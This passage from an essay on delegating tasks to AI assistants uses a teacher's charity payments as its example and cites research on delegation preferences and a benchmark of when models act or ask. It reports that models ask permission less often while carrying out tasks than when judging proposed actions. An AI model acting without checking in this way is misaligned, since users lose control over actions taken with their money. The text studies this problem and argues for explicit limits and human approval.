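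The teacher can also delegate some parts of the work and keep others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely they wanted to stay involved, and who should make the important decisions. Some wanted to keep doing parts of an activity because they valued being involved. The teacher might let the assistant compare charities and prepare the payments, but visit the food bank himself and approve every transfer.

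Limits like these should be explicit, because models are unreliable at working them out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Rewording the same question changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. Every model also stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. So a team that tests its assistant by asking "Should you check with the user first?" will overestimate how often it checks in practice. But the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so "Ask before sending more than £50, or anything to a new charity" is safer than "ask about important donations".

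If the assistant shows the teacher a completed payment and an "approve" button, he may approve many payments only because they are the default. For the larger donations, he could choose first and see the assistant's prediction afterwards. That takes him a little longer, but each choice also gives the team a new held-out case involving real money.
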